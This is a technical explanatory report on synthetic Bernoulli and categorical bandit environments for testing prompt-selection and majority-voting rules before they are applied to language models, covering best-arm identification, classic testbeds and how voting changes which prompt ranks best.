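# Synthetic Bernoulli and categorical reward environments for testing selection strategies before using them on language models

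## Arms, rewards and what counts as a selection strategy

A synthetic reward environment is a small simulation in which a researcher sets in advance how likely each of several options is to succeed. Researchers use these simulations to test rules they plan to apply to a language model. Some of these rules choose a prompt (the instructions placed in front of a user's question) and a number of answers to sample, while others pick one answer out of a batch. Simulated rewards are fast and nearly free to generate, whereas answers from a commercial model cost money and take time. Because the researcher set the probabilities, they also know which option is best and can count how often a rule finds it. The two most common kinds of simulated reward are right-or-wrong rewards and rewards graded on a short scale. The vocabulary for both comes from the much older multi-armed bandit problem.

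### The bandit problem

The name "multi-armed bandit" refers to a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay out differently. Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the basic version. An algorithm has a fixed set of actions, called arms, and a fixed number of rounds. In each round it picks one arm and collects a reward drawn from that arm's probability distribution. Each arm's distribution stays the same throughout, and each draw is independent of the earlier ones. The algorithm does not know the distributions and sees only the reward of the arm it picked, much as a doctor who gives a patient one drug never learns what another would have done. Medical trials were the original motivation, in work going back to 1933.

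Suppose a language model answers 80% of arithmetic questions correctly with prompt A and 60% with prompt B. Someone who doesn't know these rates tries each prompt five times. A will lead only about 64% of the time, the two will tie 21% of the time, and B will lead 14% of the time. With fifty tries each, B will lead about 1% of the time. Most bandit theory concerns how to allocate tries among many arms, which here are prompts, when there are too few tries to test every arm thoroughly.

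Each try in this example gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A reward that is 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise is called a Bernoulli reward. That probability is also the average reward, so one number describes the reward completely.

A categorical reward takes one of a finite list of values, each with its own fixed probability. An arm might return a grade from 0 to 4 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Its average is 2, but the average no longer describes it completely. An arm that returned a 2 every time would have the same average and would never produce a 3 or a 4, which the graded arm does in 30% of draws. Someone who takes a single answer, and cares only about the average, has no reason to prefer either. Someone who samples several answers and keeps the highest-graded one has a strong reason. (A Bernoulli reward is just the categorical case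 with two values, 0 and 1.)

The budget is the total number of sampled answers a rule may use while learning. In the two-prompt example, it is the number of tries.

### Earning while learning, or naming the best arm

A rule for spending the budget can serve either of two goals, and a rule that does well on one may do badly on the other.

Under the older goal, every reward collected counts. The usual measure is regret, which Slivkins defines as the total expected reward of always playing the best arm minus the total expected reward of the arms actually played. In the example, each try of prompt B adds 0.2 to the regret, because A would have produced 0.2 more right answers on average.

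The other goal is best-arm identification, also called pure exploration. The rule uses up its sampling budget and then picks one arm, and only that final pick counts. Performance can be measured by how often the rule picks the wrong arm, or by its simple regret, the gap in average reward between the best arm and the arm it picked. Unlike the error rate, simple regret distinguishes a near miss from a bad mistake.

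With 100 tries to divide between prompts A and B, an early-commitment rule tries each prompt five times, uses the remaining 90 tries on whichever is ahead (tossing a coin if they tie), and then picks that prompt as the better one. An equal-split rule gives each prompt 50 tries and picks the leader. The early-commitment rule has an expected regret (right answers lost during the search) of about 5.5, against 10 for the equal-split rule. But it picks the wrong prompt about a quarter of the time, against about 1% for the equal-split rule.

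*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial on severely ill patients, losses during the trial matter because every wrong treatment harms somebody. A cosmetics firm testing several formulas of a skin cream cares about the formula it ends up selling, and a poor test batch costs it no more than a good one.

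They also proved that the conflict holds for any three or more Bernoulli arms whose success probabilities all differ and are all below 1. The lower the guaranteed upper bound on a rule's cumulative regret, the higher the lower bound on its simple regret, for at least one ordering of the arms. This happens because the best arm may open with a run of zeros, and a rule designed for low cumulative regret soon stops sampling such an arm. If the rule achieves the best possible cumulative regret, which grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, it stops after a run so short that it is not especially rare. Its simple regret can then shrink no faster than some power of the budget, whereas under uniform exploration it shrinks exponentially.

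That result applies to large budgets, however. Bubeck and colleagues also found, in theory and in simulations, that rules designed for low cumulative regret can do better on simple regret when the budget is small or moderate. A search over hundreds of arms with a budget of a few thousand answers may well fall in that range, which is one reason to test the rules against each other instead of choosing one from a theorem.

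The budget needed depends mostly on how close the arms are. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) measures the difficulty of finding the best arm by summing the inverse squares of the gaps between the best arm and each of the others. For prompts at 80% and 60%, the result is 25. Raising B to 70% makes it 100, so halving the gap requires roughly four times the budget. A researcher who invents the probabilities sets this difficulty directly.

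Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, argue that the goal in choosing a prompt is to identify the best arm, and they criticize earlier work for borrowing rules built to minimize regret. Someone searching for a prompt wants one good prompt to deploy afterwards, and the poor answers seen during the search are discarded. The search does use up model calls and the resources needed to judge the answers, so they explicitly limit the number of calls. Their argument about the goal seems right, but it does not by itself settle which rule performs best at a given budget, for the reason Bubeck and colleagues give.

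### Why a language model fits the picture

A language model can give different answers to the same question. At each step, it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, until the answer is complete. If the prompt, question and settings are fixed, this process defines a single probability distribution over whole answers. If nothing carries over between requests, repeated requests are independent draws from that distribution. Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) build their study of prompt choice on this assumption in *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models*.

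A language model's answer is text, so it has to be converted to a number before a bandit algorithm can use it as a reward. Where the right answer is known, as in arithmetic, a checker compares the model's answer with it and returns 1 or 0, which makes the reward Bernoulli. Where quality is a matter of degree, as in a summary, a reward model trained to score answers can provide a proxy for quality. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) uses both on the same answers. The checker defines correctness, and the reward model is a possibly noisy proxy for it that takes fewer resources to run. Reward-model scores can fall anywhere on a scale, so a researcher has to group them into a finite number of values to use them as categorical rewards. The same paper assumes that every question has a nonzero chance of drawing a correct answer. If a question had no such chance, more sampling would not help.

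A setting called temperature controls how random a language model's answers are. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, so repeating a question usually gives the same answer. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) describes a bandit experiment with six prompts, multiple-choice questions and one call per try at temperature 0. The reward still varies between tries because the questions change.

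The question and the answer are therefore both sources of randomness, and Shi and colleagues combine them in the reward of a single arm. This is harmless when each question gets one answer, but it matters when a rule samples several answers to the same question. Suppose one prompt always solves half of the questions and never solves the other half, while another solves every question half of the time. With one answer per question, both are Bernoulli arms with probability 0.5 and are indistinguishable. With ten answers per question, they are easy to tell apart because the first prompt's ten answers are all right or all wrong. An environment for testing rules that sample the same question repeatedly therefore needs a separate probability for each pair of prompt and question.

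The choice of what to call an arm is a matter of convenience:

- For Shi and colleagues an arm is a prompt.
- In *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) an arm is a whole language model. The task is to find the most accurate of about 2,200 models, and the paper's bandit algorithm needed up to 46% fewer calls than an earlier one.
- *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which is about training, holds the prompt fixed and treats the answer as the arm, after grouping the many possible answers into a few recurring lines of reasoning.
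- For Mahmud and colleagues an arm is a prompt together with a number of samples, and "arm" has that meaning from here on unless the text says otherwise.

Arms in this last sense differ in how many answers they use per try. One try of a prompt with 32 samples uses 32 answers, so a limit of 3,200 answers allows 3,200 tries of a one-sample arm but only 100 tries of a 32-sample arm.

### Exploration rules and aggregation rules

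Writers on this subject use "selection strategy" for two different things, both of which involve sampling a language model repeatedly and then choosing.

An exploration rule determines which arm to sample next during the search for the best arm. For example, it might sample every arm equally often, or sample the current leader most of the time and a random arm occasionally. When the budget runs out, the rule stops sampling and returns an arm.

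An aggregation rule turns several sampled answers to a question into the one answer the user gets. Majority voting returns the most frequent answer, so if five samples give 12, 12, 15, 12 and 9, it returns 12. Mahmud and colleagues break ties by choosing at random among the leading answers. Best-of-N samples N answers, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Voting needs no scores, but the answers must be short and definite enough to match, so it suits arithmetic and multiple choice. Best-of-N can also handle summaries and letters, as long as there is a way to score them.

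In a search over prompts and sample counts, the aggregation rule runs inside each step of the exploration rule. For example, if the exploration rule picks prompt B with five samples, the model answers one question five times, majority voting reduces the five answers to one, and a checker compares that answer with the known solution. The exploration rule receives a 1 if they match and a 0 if they don't, the budget falls by five, and the rule picks its next arm. After deployment, exploration stops and there is no known solution to check against, but majority voting still runs on every question a user asks.

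Exploration rules and aggregation rules need separate tests. To compare exploration rules, a researcher fixes the aggregation rule and measures how good an arm each exploration rule selects for the same budget. To compare aggregation rules, the researcher fixes the prompt and the number of samples and measures the quality of the final answers. Finding that majority voting beats best-of-N is therefore not evidence about how to explore. Still, the aggregation rule changes the exploration problem because it helps determine each arm's reward. The best prompt for a single answer may not be the best prompt for a vote among sixteen, which is the main reason Mahmud and colleagues give for choosing the prompt and the number of samples together.

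*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) divides the literature into work that uses bandit rules to improve a language-model system, which includes prompt selection, and work that uses a language model to improve a bandit algorithm. Other studies test the language model itself as the player in a bandit game. In *TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025), models picked slot machines from written reports of wins and losses, and *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that the names given to the arms can bias a model towards the wrong one. The environments in this report test the selection rule instead, and the model, or a table of probabilities in its place, only supplies the rewards.

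## Why researchers invent reward distributions

Researchers who invent reward probabilities instead of measuring them give up realism, but they can calculate how far each choice falls short of the best one. *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (Chapelle and Li, 2011) compared rules for choosing which ad to show a visitor to a web page. Chapelle and Li worked at Yahoo and had plenty of data, but a log only records how a visitor responded to the ad they saw, not whether they would have clicked one of the other eligible ads, of which there were 1,364 on average. They therefore kept the real visits and ads but generated the clicks from a formula, so they knew the click probability of every ad.

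Invented rewards also take little compute to generate, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times. If a rule picks the wrong arm 10% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 100 runs will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, and an estimate from 10,000 runs by about 0.3. Khair and Komiyama (2026), in *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms*, ran two rules 10,000 times on each of twelve problems, using about 725 million simulated rewards per rule. Recording that many answers from a language model would take graphics processors a very long time. Even with 10,000 runs, some comparisons were inconclusive, such as one problem where the two rules had error rates of 7.7% and 7.5%.

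The researcher also decides how hard the problem is. In their simplest simulations, Chapelle and Li used 10 or 100 arms, gave the best one a success probability of 0.5 and all the others either 0.4 or 0.48, and averaged over 100 runs. With ten arms, narrowing the gap from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the sum of the inverse squared gaps, the measure of difficulty from the previous section, from 900 to 22,500. They also tried a best arm at 0.1 with nine others at 0.08, which keeps the gap at 0.02 but makes the rewards less noisy. A Bernoulli reward with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.1, so choosing an arm's average also fixes its noise. Changing the noise alone requires categorical rewards or bell-curve (Gaussian) noise like Khair and Komiyama's.

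Theorems about bandits rely on assumptions such as independent draws from fixed distributions, and researchers can design a synthetic environment to satisfy them. Chapelle and Li used such an environment to test Thompson sampling, a rule that picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. In 1985, Lai and Robbins had proved a lower limit on how fast regret must grow in the long run. Calculating this limit requires the true success probabilities, which Chapelle and Li knew because they had set them. They found that the regret of Thompson sampling grew at close to the slowest possible rate. At the time, theorists had proved little more than that the rule eventually converges.

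A researcher can also break an assumption on purpose. Suppose a supplier replaces a language model halfway through a search over prompts. Prompt A is right 30% of the time before the change and 90% after it, while prompt B is right 50% of the time throughout. A is better on average, 60% to 50%, but a rule that discards the weaker prompt a quarter of the way through will usually discard A. In *Best of both worlds*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) warn that rules that eliminate arms early can fail this way, and prove that sampling arms uniformly at random is close to the best protection against the worst case. They also prove that in general no rule can be optimal for independent rewards and equally safe against arbitrary ones. The proof constructs two environments that have different best arms but are hard to distinguish because they differ in one rarely sampled arm.

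### A short history of bandit testbeds

The best-known testbed, from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (first edition 1998), consists of 2,000 random problems with ten arms each. Sutton and Barto drew every arm's average reward from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and added noise of variance 1 to each reward. They ran each rule for 1,000 rounds per problem and plotted the average reward it collected. Bandits are the simplest case of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards. Until about 2014, researchers in that field were likely to start by replicating the textbook's experiments, according to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023).

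That testbed measures how much reward a strategy collects while it learns. For best-arm identification, *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) defines seven Bernoulli problems in which the best arm always has probability 0.5. The paper's theory implies that a budget about equal to the difficulty measure (which counts the smallest gap twice in the sum) should be enough to find the best arm with reasonable probability. If so, very different problems should give similar error rates once the budget matches the difficulty. The last column of the table gives the difficulty, calculated from the stated probabilities.

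| Problem | Arms | Success probabilities of the other arms | Budget | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | all 0.4 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 20 | five at 0.42, fourteen at 0.38 | 2,000 | 1,910 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 minus 0.37², 0.37³ and 0.37⁴ | 2,000 | 6,140 |
| 4 | 6 | one at 0.42, two at 0.4, two at 0.35 | 600 | 600 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.45, 0.425 and so on down to 0.125 | 4,000 | 1,330 |
| 6 | 20 | one at 0.48, eighteen at 0.37 | 6,000 | 6,070 |
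| 7 | 30 | five at 0.45, fourteen at 0.43, ten at 0.38 | 6,000, then 12,000 | 5,950 |

Audibert and colleagues reported error rates of the same order on all seven problems and took this as support for the theory. They don't state how many runs they averaged. The budget matches the difficulty on only five of them. Problem 5 would match if its gaps started at 0.025 instead of 0.05, which suggests an error in the printed formula, but problem 3 is about three times as hard as its budget implies. Readers can check this because the whole environment fits in a table.

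The successive rejects rule splits the budget into phases and drops the arm with the lowest average after each one. It beat equal sampling and an older elimination method on all seven problems. Problem 6 was designed to make another rule by the same researchers perform badly. That adaptive rule has no proven guarantee, but with its standard setting it made fewer errors than successive rejects on all seven problems, including problem 6.

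*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced sequential halving, which drops the worse half of the remaining arms after each phase. In the paper's simulations, it beat the existing rules and handled larger problems better. *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shahrampour, Noshad and Tarokh, 2016) tested a new rule against sequential halving and earlier rules on many of the same settings. Shi and colleagues later applied sequential halving to prompts.

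Chapelle and Li's paper has both simulations and real data, so one can check whether the simulated ranking of strategies held on the real data. In the simulations, Thompson sampling had lower regret than UCB, a rule that picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. One simulation imitated a news site, with ten articles, occasional replacements, and clicks that reached the rule in batches. UCB's regret was 2.7 times that of Thompson sampling when the rule saw each click immediately, and 3.8 times when clicks arrived in batches of 1,000 rounds.

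In the advertising test, which used real visits but generated clicks, the ranking was the same but the margin was smaller. At their best settings, Thompson sampling had a regret of 3.7% and a version of UCB had 4.1%. Thompson sampling with too little exploration had a regret of 4.5%, so the setting mattered about as much as the choice of method. Always showing the ad with the highest estimated click rate had a regret of 5.0%, compared with 32% for choosing ads at random.

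The news test used real clicks. For a week in June 2009, Yahoo showed some of its visitors an article picked at random from a pool of about 20, which produced over 34 million events. To test a rule on such a log, a researcher keeps only the events where the rule would have picked the article the visitor saw, or roughly one in 20. With 1,364 ads, far too few events would match, so Chapelle and Li generated the ad clicks. In the news test, UCB did well when feedback arrived every ten minutes but fell behind as the delay grew. Thompson sampling was clearly better than the other rules only when the delay reached an hour.

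The simulation correctly predicted that delay hurts UCB more than Thompson sampling, but it also predicted a large lead for Thompson sampling at every delay, which the news test did not show. The simulated click probabilities averaged 0.5, far above real click rates on news. The simulated rules also used no information about visitors, whereas the rules in the news test used each visitor's age, location and browsing habits. Either difference might explain the discrepancy.

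### Refuting a rule and ranking rules

A single invented problem can refute the claim that one strategy is always better than another. Khair and Komiyama's new version of successive rejects uses less of the budget on the early eliminations and more on the last few arms. They proved that in the worst case its error rate eventually shrinks faster than the original's as the budget grows. With 40 arms, the guaranteed exponent is nearly twice as large. But the new version isn't always the better choice. On one invented problem with 40 arms and a budget of 8,000, it picked the wrong arm 15.9% of the time, against 5.0% for the original. It had sampled each arm only 27 times before the first elimination, compared with 53 for the original, so it ran a greater risk of eliminating the best arm early. The theorem is still true, since it concerns the worst case with very large budgets.

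In the same experiments, the new version had the lower error rate on ten of the twelve problems, and on nine of those ten the difference was too large to attribute to chance. But the twelve weren't chosen at random from the problems people actually face, so the result doesn't mean the new version has a five-in-six chance of winning on the next one. A set with more instances like the one above would have reversed the ranking.

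The choice of test problems can decide which selection rule wins. Shahrampour and colleagues propose a version of successive rejects with an adjustable exponent p. By the time s arms remain, each has received a number of samples proportional to 1/s^p. Setting p = 1 gives the original rule, and a larger p saves more of the budget for the final comparisons. They prove an upper bound on the error rate for any p and any set of gaps, which makes it easy to compute the budget needed for a given guarantee. Take 40 arms with the best at 0.5. If all the others are at 0.4, the rule with p = 2 needs about nine times the budget of the rule with p = 1. If one rival is at 0.48 and the other 38 arms are at 0.1, p = 2 needs less than half the budget of p = 1. These figures are based on guarantees, and the actual error rates may differ less, but a researcher who favoured either setting could easily find a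 plausible family of problems to support it. Shahrampour and colleagues say openly that they aim to win in named patterns of gaps, and they advise choosing p to suit the pattern.

Khair and Komiyama note that several theorists have proved that no rule performs optimally on every instance with a fixed budget, so a longer search won't find one. Some comparisons between rules do hold on every instance, but they have to be proved because simulations can't establish them. Imbens, Qin and Wager proved in *Admissibility of Completely Randomized Trials* (2025) that with three or more arms, some simple adaptive rules beat equal sampling on every instance, judged by how fast the error rate shrinks as the budget grows. With only two arms, equal sampling is optimal, according to Audibert and colleagues.

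For reinforcement learning in general, Patterson and colleagues similarly recommend small diagnostic environments that isolate the one difficulty a method should overcome, so that the researcher is confident of the outcome beforehand. Their main example is Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem from 1995. Baird designed it to make a standard method for predicting future reward fail when it learns from data gathered under a different policy from the one it is evaluating. Other methods have since done poorly on it too. One of them should converge in theory, but its estimates vary so much that it converges very poorly in practice.

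Patterson and colleagues see much less value in ranking algorithms by their scores on small simulations. Researchers can bias a comparison by adjusting an environment until a familiar algorithm works on it, then using it to compare that algorithm with others. They can also be misled by a badly chosen collection of environments. Researchers who concentrated on Atari games known to be hard to explore missed that occasionally acting at random did better across the whole Atari collection than the more elaborate methods they were developing. Patterson and colleagues also advise caution with randomly generated problems, which tend not to resemble the problems people care about. That is a fair objection to the ten-armed testbed if someone reads its averages as a general ranking.

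A ranking is informative when data justify the family of problems. Someone choosing among 40 prompts for arithmetic needs a rule that performs best when the gaps between average rewards are like theirs, even if it doesn't win on every conceivable problem. Khair and Komiyama partly justify their problems with data by taking the average rewards for two of the twelve from real datasets. The new version cut the error rate from 24.9% to 18.3% on the problem based on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and made no clear difference on the one based on Open Bandit, a log of recommendations from a fashion site. In both cases, though, the data justify only the gaps, because the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and star ratings and clicks don't vary that way.

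The reply seems right to me in principle for prompts too, but measuring the gaps between prompts takes more data than one might expect. Suppose 40 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a pilot study tests each on 50 questions. By luck alone, the best prompt will score about 84% and the worst about 56%. A researcher who copied those scores into a synthetic environment would be testing selection rules on a problem with a clear winner, even though the real prompts are equally accurate.

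## Bernoulli environments: right or wrong answers under majority voting

Mahmud and colleagues designed their first synthetic environment, Synth-Bernoulli, so that some prompts look best when the model answers once but do worse than others when it answers many times and takes a majority vote. They did not estimate its probabilities from pilot data.

The environment has 32 prompts and 520 questions, of which 240 are easy, 160 are medium and 120 are hard. The selection rule isn't given a question's difficulty. Each pair of prompt and question has its own success probability. An arm is a prompt combined with a number of samples from 1 to 32, so there are 1,024 arms. Each try of an arm ends in a majority vote, which scores 1 if more than half of the samples are right, 0 if fewer than half are, and 0.5 for a tie, the average score if a fair coin toss decided it.

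Each sample also has a cost, which differs between prompts and averages 0.02. The final reward is the vote's score minus the total cost multiplied by a weight of 0, 0.2 or 1. At full weight, 32 samples cost about 0.64, or nearly two thirds of a right answer. (The paper's appendix gives the variance of the costs as 0.005. That would make about 39% of them negative, so 0.005 is probably the standard deviation.)

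Prompts come in two types. "Deceiving" prompts have a high average accuracy but a low success rate on hard questions, while "all-rounders" are moderately accurate on every tier. The appendix describes both types in words but doesn't list their success rates. Mahmud and colleagues generated 200 such environments and averaged their results over them.

To see how the trap works, suppose a deceiving prompt succeeds at a rate of 0.95 on easy questions, 0.8 on medium ones and 0.2 on hard ones, while an all-rounder succeeds at 0.7 on everything. With one sample, the deceiving prompt has the higher average success rate, 0.73 to 0.70. The table gives the best odd number of samples for each prompt and the resulting average reward, with a penalty of 0.02 per sample.

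| Weight on cost | Deceiving prompt | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 samples, 0.77 | 31 samples, 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 3 samples, 0.75 | 17 samples, 0.89 |
| 1 | 1 sample, 0.71 | 5 samples, 0.74 |

The all-rounder wins in all three cost settings, although a search that sampled only one answer per question would have rejected it. The best number of samples depends heavily on the cost.

### What a vote does to a success rate

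Let q be the probability that one sample is right. The number of right answers among N independent samples follows the binomial distribution, so the probability that the vote succeeds is

V(N, q) = Σ C(N, k) q^k (1 − q)^(N − k), summed over every k greater than N/2,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N samples are right. If N is even, half of the term for k = N/2 is added for ties. With three samples the formula reduces to 3q² − 2q³. A question with a success rate of 0.9 then has a 0.972 chance of a correct vote, and a question at 0.4 has a 0.352 chance.

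Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, explains why more votes help or hurt by considering the effect of adding two votes to an odd number. The two new votes can change the outcome only if the margin was one vote. Either the right answer was behind by one and both new votes are right, or it was ahead by one and both are wrong. The probabilities of these two events are in the ratio q to 1 − q, where q is the chance that a single vote is right. Each extra pair of votes therefore makes a correct outcome more likely if q is above 0.5, less likely if q is below 0.5, and equally likely if q is exactly 0.5. As the number of votes grows, the share of right votes approaches q, so the chance of a correct outcome approaches 1 if q is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below.

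If votes are independent and each is more likely right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as votes are added. This is essentially the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) names as the basis for majority voting in competition mathematics. Convergence can be very slow. Reaching a 99% chance of a correct majority takes five votes when each vote has a 0.9 probability of being right, about 90 votes at 0.62, and about 13,500 at 0.51.

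When ties are broken by a fair coin toss, majority voting is exactly as accurate with an even number of votes as with one vote fewer. If one of ten votes is discarded at random, a side that was ahead stays ahead, because it led by at least two, and a tie becomes a coin toss, so nine votes succeed as often as ten. In Synth-Bernoulli, every arm with an even number of samples therefore has the same accuracy as the arm with one sample fewer, and a lower expected reward whenever samples are penalized. Without a penalty, at least two arms always share the highest expected reward. A rule that picks the 32-sample arm instead of the 31-sample one then loses nothing, so average reward, which Mahmud and colleagues use, is a better measure here than the share of runs that find one designated best arm.

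### Two prompts that change places

Mahmud and colleagues use two prompts and two questions to illustrate the problem. Prompt 1 answers the first question correctly with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.9. Prompt 2 has a probability of 0.62 on both. The paper gives the accuracies for one sample and for ten, and the other rows follow from the formula.

| Samples | Prompt 1, first question | Prompt 1, second question | Prompt 1, average | Prompt 2 |
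|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.900 | 0.650 | 0.620 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.972 | 0.662 | 0.677 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.991 | 0.654 | 0.717 |
| 10 | 0.267 | 0.999 | 0.633 | 0.774 |
| 32 | 0.128 | 1.000 | 0.564 | 0.914 |

Prompt 2 is more accurate from three samples onwards. Voting can raise prompt 1's accuracy only a little on its second question, where it is nearly always right already, but can lower it a lot on its first. Prompt 1's average accuracy rises slightly at three votes and then falls towards 0.5 as more votes are added, while prompt 2's approaches 1. Someone who picked the prompt by its single-shot accuracy and then deployed it with ten votes would lose 14 percentage points of accuracy and get worse answers than without voting.

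*Model Capability Dominates* notes that a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and uses a common rule of thumb to compute an "effective" number of votes, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between errors. When the two questions are pooled, two samples from Prompt 1 on the same question have a correlation of 0.27, because both are likely to be wrong on the first question and right on the second. By this formula, ten votes are worth about three independent ones, which would raise accuracy from 0.65 to about 0.72. Accuracy actually falls to 0.63, because the formula treats correlation only as a loss of information, while on the first question more votes make a wrong result more likely.

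The ranking of real prompts can also change as the number of votes grows. Mahmud and colleagues tested three hand-written prompts on MATH, a set of competition problems, and found that the best prompt at a low budget fell behind another as the number of votes rose towards 16. *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared eight prompting strategies on six models and six benchmarks. More elaborate strategies sometimes led with few samples, but the plain instruction "Let's think step by step" had the best average accuracy on every model with many samples. About 80% of the individual results followed this pattern.

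Much less accuracy was at stake than in the two-prompt example, though. Among the five strategies that simply sample and vote, the plain instruction's estimated accuracy with unlimited votes was only 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points above the runner-up's, depending on the model. A synthetic environment with a large gap between deceiving prompts and all-rounders can show that the trap exists, but not how much accuracy a typical user would lose by falling into it.

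### When the average is enough

Ordinary prompt optimization picks the prompt with the best average score for single answers. Mahmud and colleagues prove that this prompt is also best after aggregation when aggregation is affine, meaning that the aggregated reward equals the single-answer average times a positive constant, plus another constant, with the same two constants for every prompt and question. This relation still holds after averaging over questions, and applying it to every prompt's score doesn't change their ranking.

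They mention predicting a number by averaging several predictions, scored by squared error, as a task where the best prompt can stay the same as samples are added. If each prompt's predictions are right on average for every question, averaging N of them divides every prompt's expected error by N, so the best prompt stays the best. If some prompts are biased, the order can change, because averaging reduces random error but not bias. A slightly biased prompt with consistent predictions can beat an unbiased, noisier one with one sample and lose to it with ten.

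Majority voting is affine in q only for one or two samples, where V(N, q) equals q. From three samples on, V is nonlinear in q, and its average over the questions depends on how the success rates are spread around 0.5. An affine V is sufficient to keep the ranking of prompts fixed as the number of votes changes, but it is not necessary. If each prompt had the same success rate on every question, the prompt with the highest rate would win at every number of votes, because V rises with q. The ranking of two prompts can change only if at least one of them has a success rate that varies across questions, which is why Synth-Bernoulli needs its tiers of difficulty.

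Liu's five invented populations of questions show how much the spread of success rates across questions matters, since all five have a single-shot accuracy of 0.75. If a quarter of the questions are always answered incorrectly and the rest always correctly, voting has no effect. If a third have a success rate of 0.25 and the rest are always answered correctly, accuracy falls quickly to 0.67. With 30% of questions at 0.4 and 70% at 0.9, accuracy rises until five votes and then falls to 0.70. With 5/24 of the questions at 0.2, another 5/24 at 0.6 and the rest at 1, accuracy dips until five votes and ends at 0.79. With about half of the questions at 0.51 and the others at 1, accuracy eventually reaches 1, but 31 votes add less than two percentage points.

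These reversals occur because majority-vote accuracy settles after a few votes on questions far from 0.5 but keeps changing for much longer on questions close to 0.5. An environment that stops at 32 samples may therefore rank two prompts differently from one that stops at 5 or 500. Liu also cites a 2024 experiment in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice physics questions rose and then fell with more votes, so this pattern also occurs outside invented populations.

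A researcher who wants realistic success rates needs many samples per question to estimate how the rates are spread across questions. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows what can be learned from two samples per question. The share of right answers gives the average success rate, and the share of questions with two right answers gives the average squared success rate. If single-sample accuracy is above 0.5 and pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none, a majority vote over three samples is certain to be more accurate than a single sample.

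Prompt 2 passes this test, with 47% of pairs split and 14% both wrong. Prompt 1 fails it, with 33% split and 18.5% both wrong, although three votes actually help it a little. Given prompt 1's two figures, its accuracy must be between 0.64 and 0.73 with three votes, but could be anywhere between 0.32 and 0.98 with unlimited votes. Two samples per question are therefore enough to roughly predict the effect of going from one vote to three, but nearly useless for filling in an environment that goes up to 32 samples. The same problem affects the choice of model, since in Liu's experiments on two yes-or-no language tasks, a model with lower single-call accuracy overtook another after voting.

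### Wrong answers that scatter

A vote over Bernoulli rewards counts all wrong answers as one answer. This is exact for yes-or-no questions. In arithmetic, however, wrong answers such as 15 and 9 split the vote, so the correct answer can win with well under half of the votes. Synth-Bernoulli is the only one of Mahmud and colleagues' voting environments that combines the wrong answers.

This example is an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.4 and six wrong answers have probability 0.1 each. With three samples, the correct answer gets at least two votes with probability 0.352, which is the chance of success under a Bernoulli model. But the correct answer can also win with one vote if the other two samples give different wrong answers. This three-way tie has probability 0.36, and a random tie-break picks the correct answer a third of the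 time, which adds 0.12. The correct answer therefore wins with probability 0.472.

With ten samples, majority voting picks the correct answer with probability about 0.76 in the categorical model and 0.27 in the Bernoulli model. As the number of samples grows, the categorical probability approaches 1 because the correct answer is four times as common as any wrong one, while the Bernoulli probability approaches 0 because correct answers make up less than half of the total.

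The Bernoulli figure can be too low but never too high because, as Liu notes in the two-call paper, a strict majority of right answers also wins a vote among distinct answers. The size of the error varies by prompt, so it can distort comparisons. If wrong answers in the two-prompt example are also spread over six equally likely values, prompt 1 scores 0.73 with three votes and 0.88 with ten, while prompt 2 scores 0.75 and 0.98. Prompt 2 still overtakes prompt 1, but prompt 1 now improves with more votes and ends at 1, as prompt 2 does, instead of at 0.5. Part of the penalty on deceiving prompts in a Bernoulli environment therefore comes from treating all wrong answers as the same answer.

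The ranking of two prompting strategies can also change with the number of votes. Liu, Li and colleagues describe a grade-school arithmetic question for which one strategy gives the right answer with probability 0.64 and two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.01. The plain step-by-step instruction gives the right answer with probability 0.6 and two wrong ones with probability 0.2 each. With three votes, the majority answer is right more often under the first strategy (0.709 against 0.696), but with five votes it is right less often (0.757 against 0.769). On a single question, a Bernoulli model always ranks the strategy with the higher success rate first, so it would rank the first strategy higher at every number of votes.

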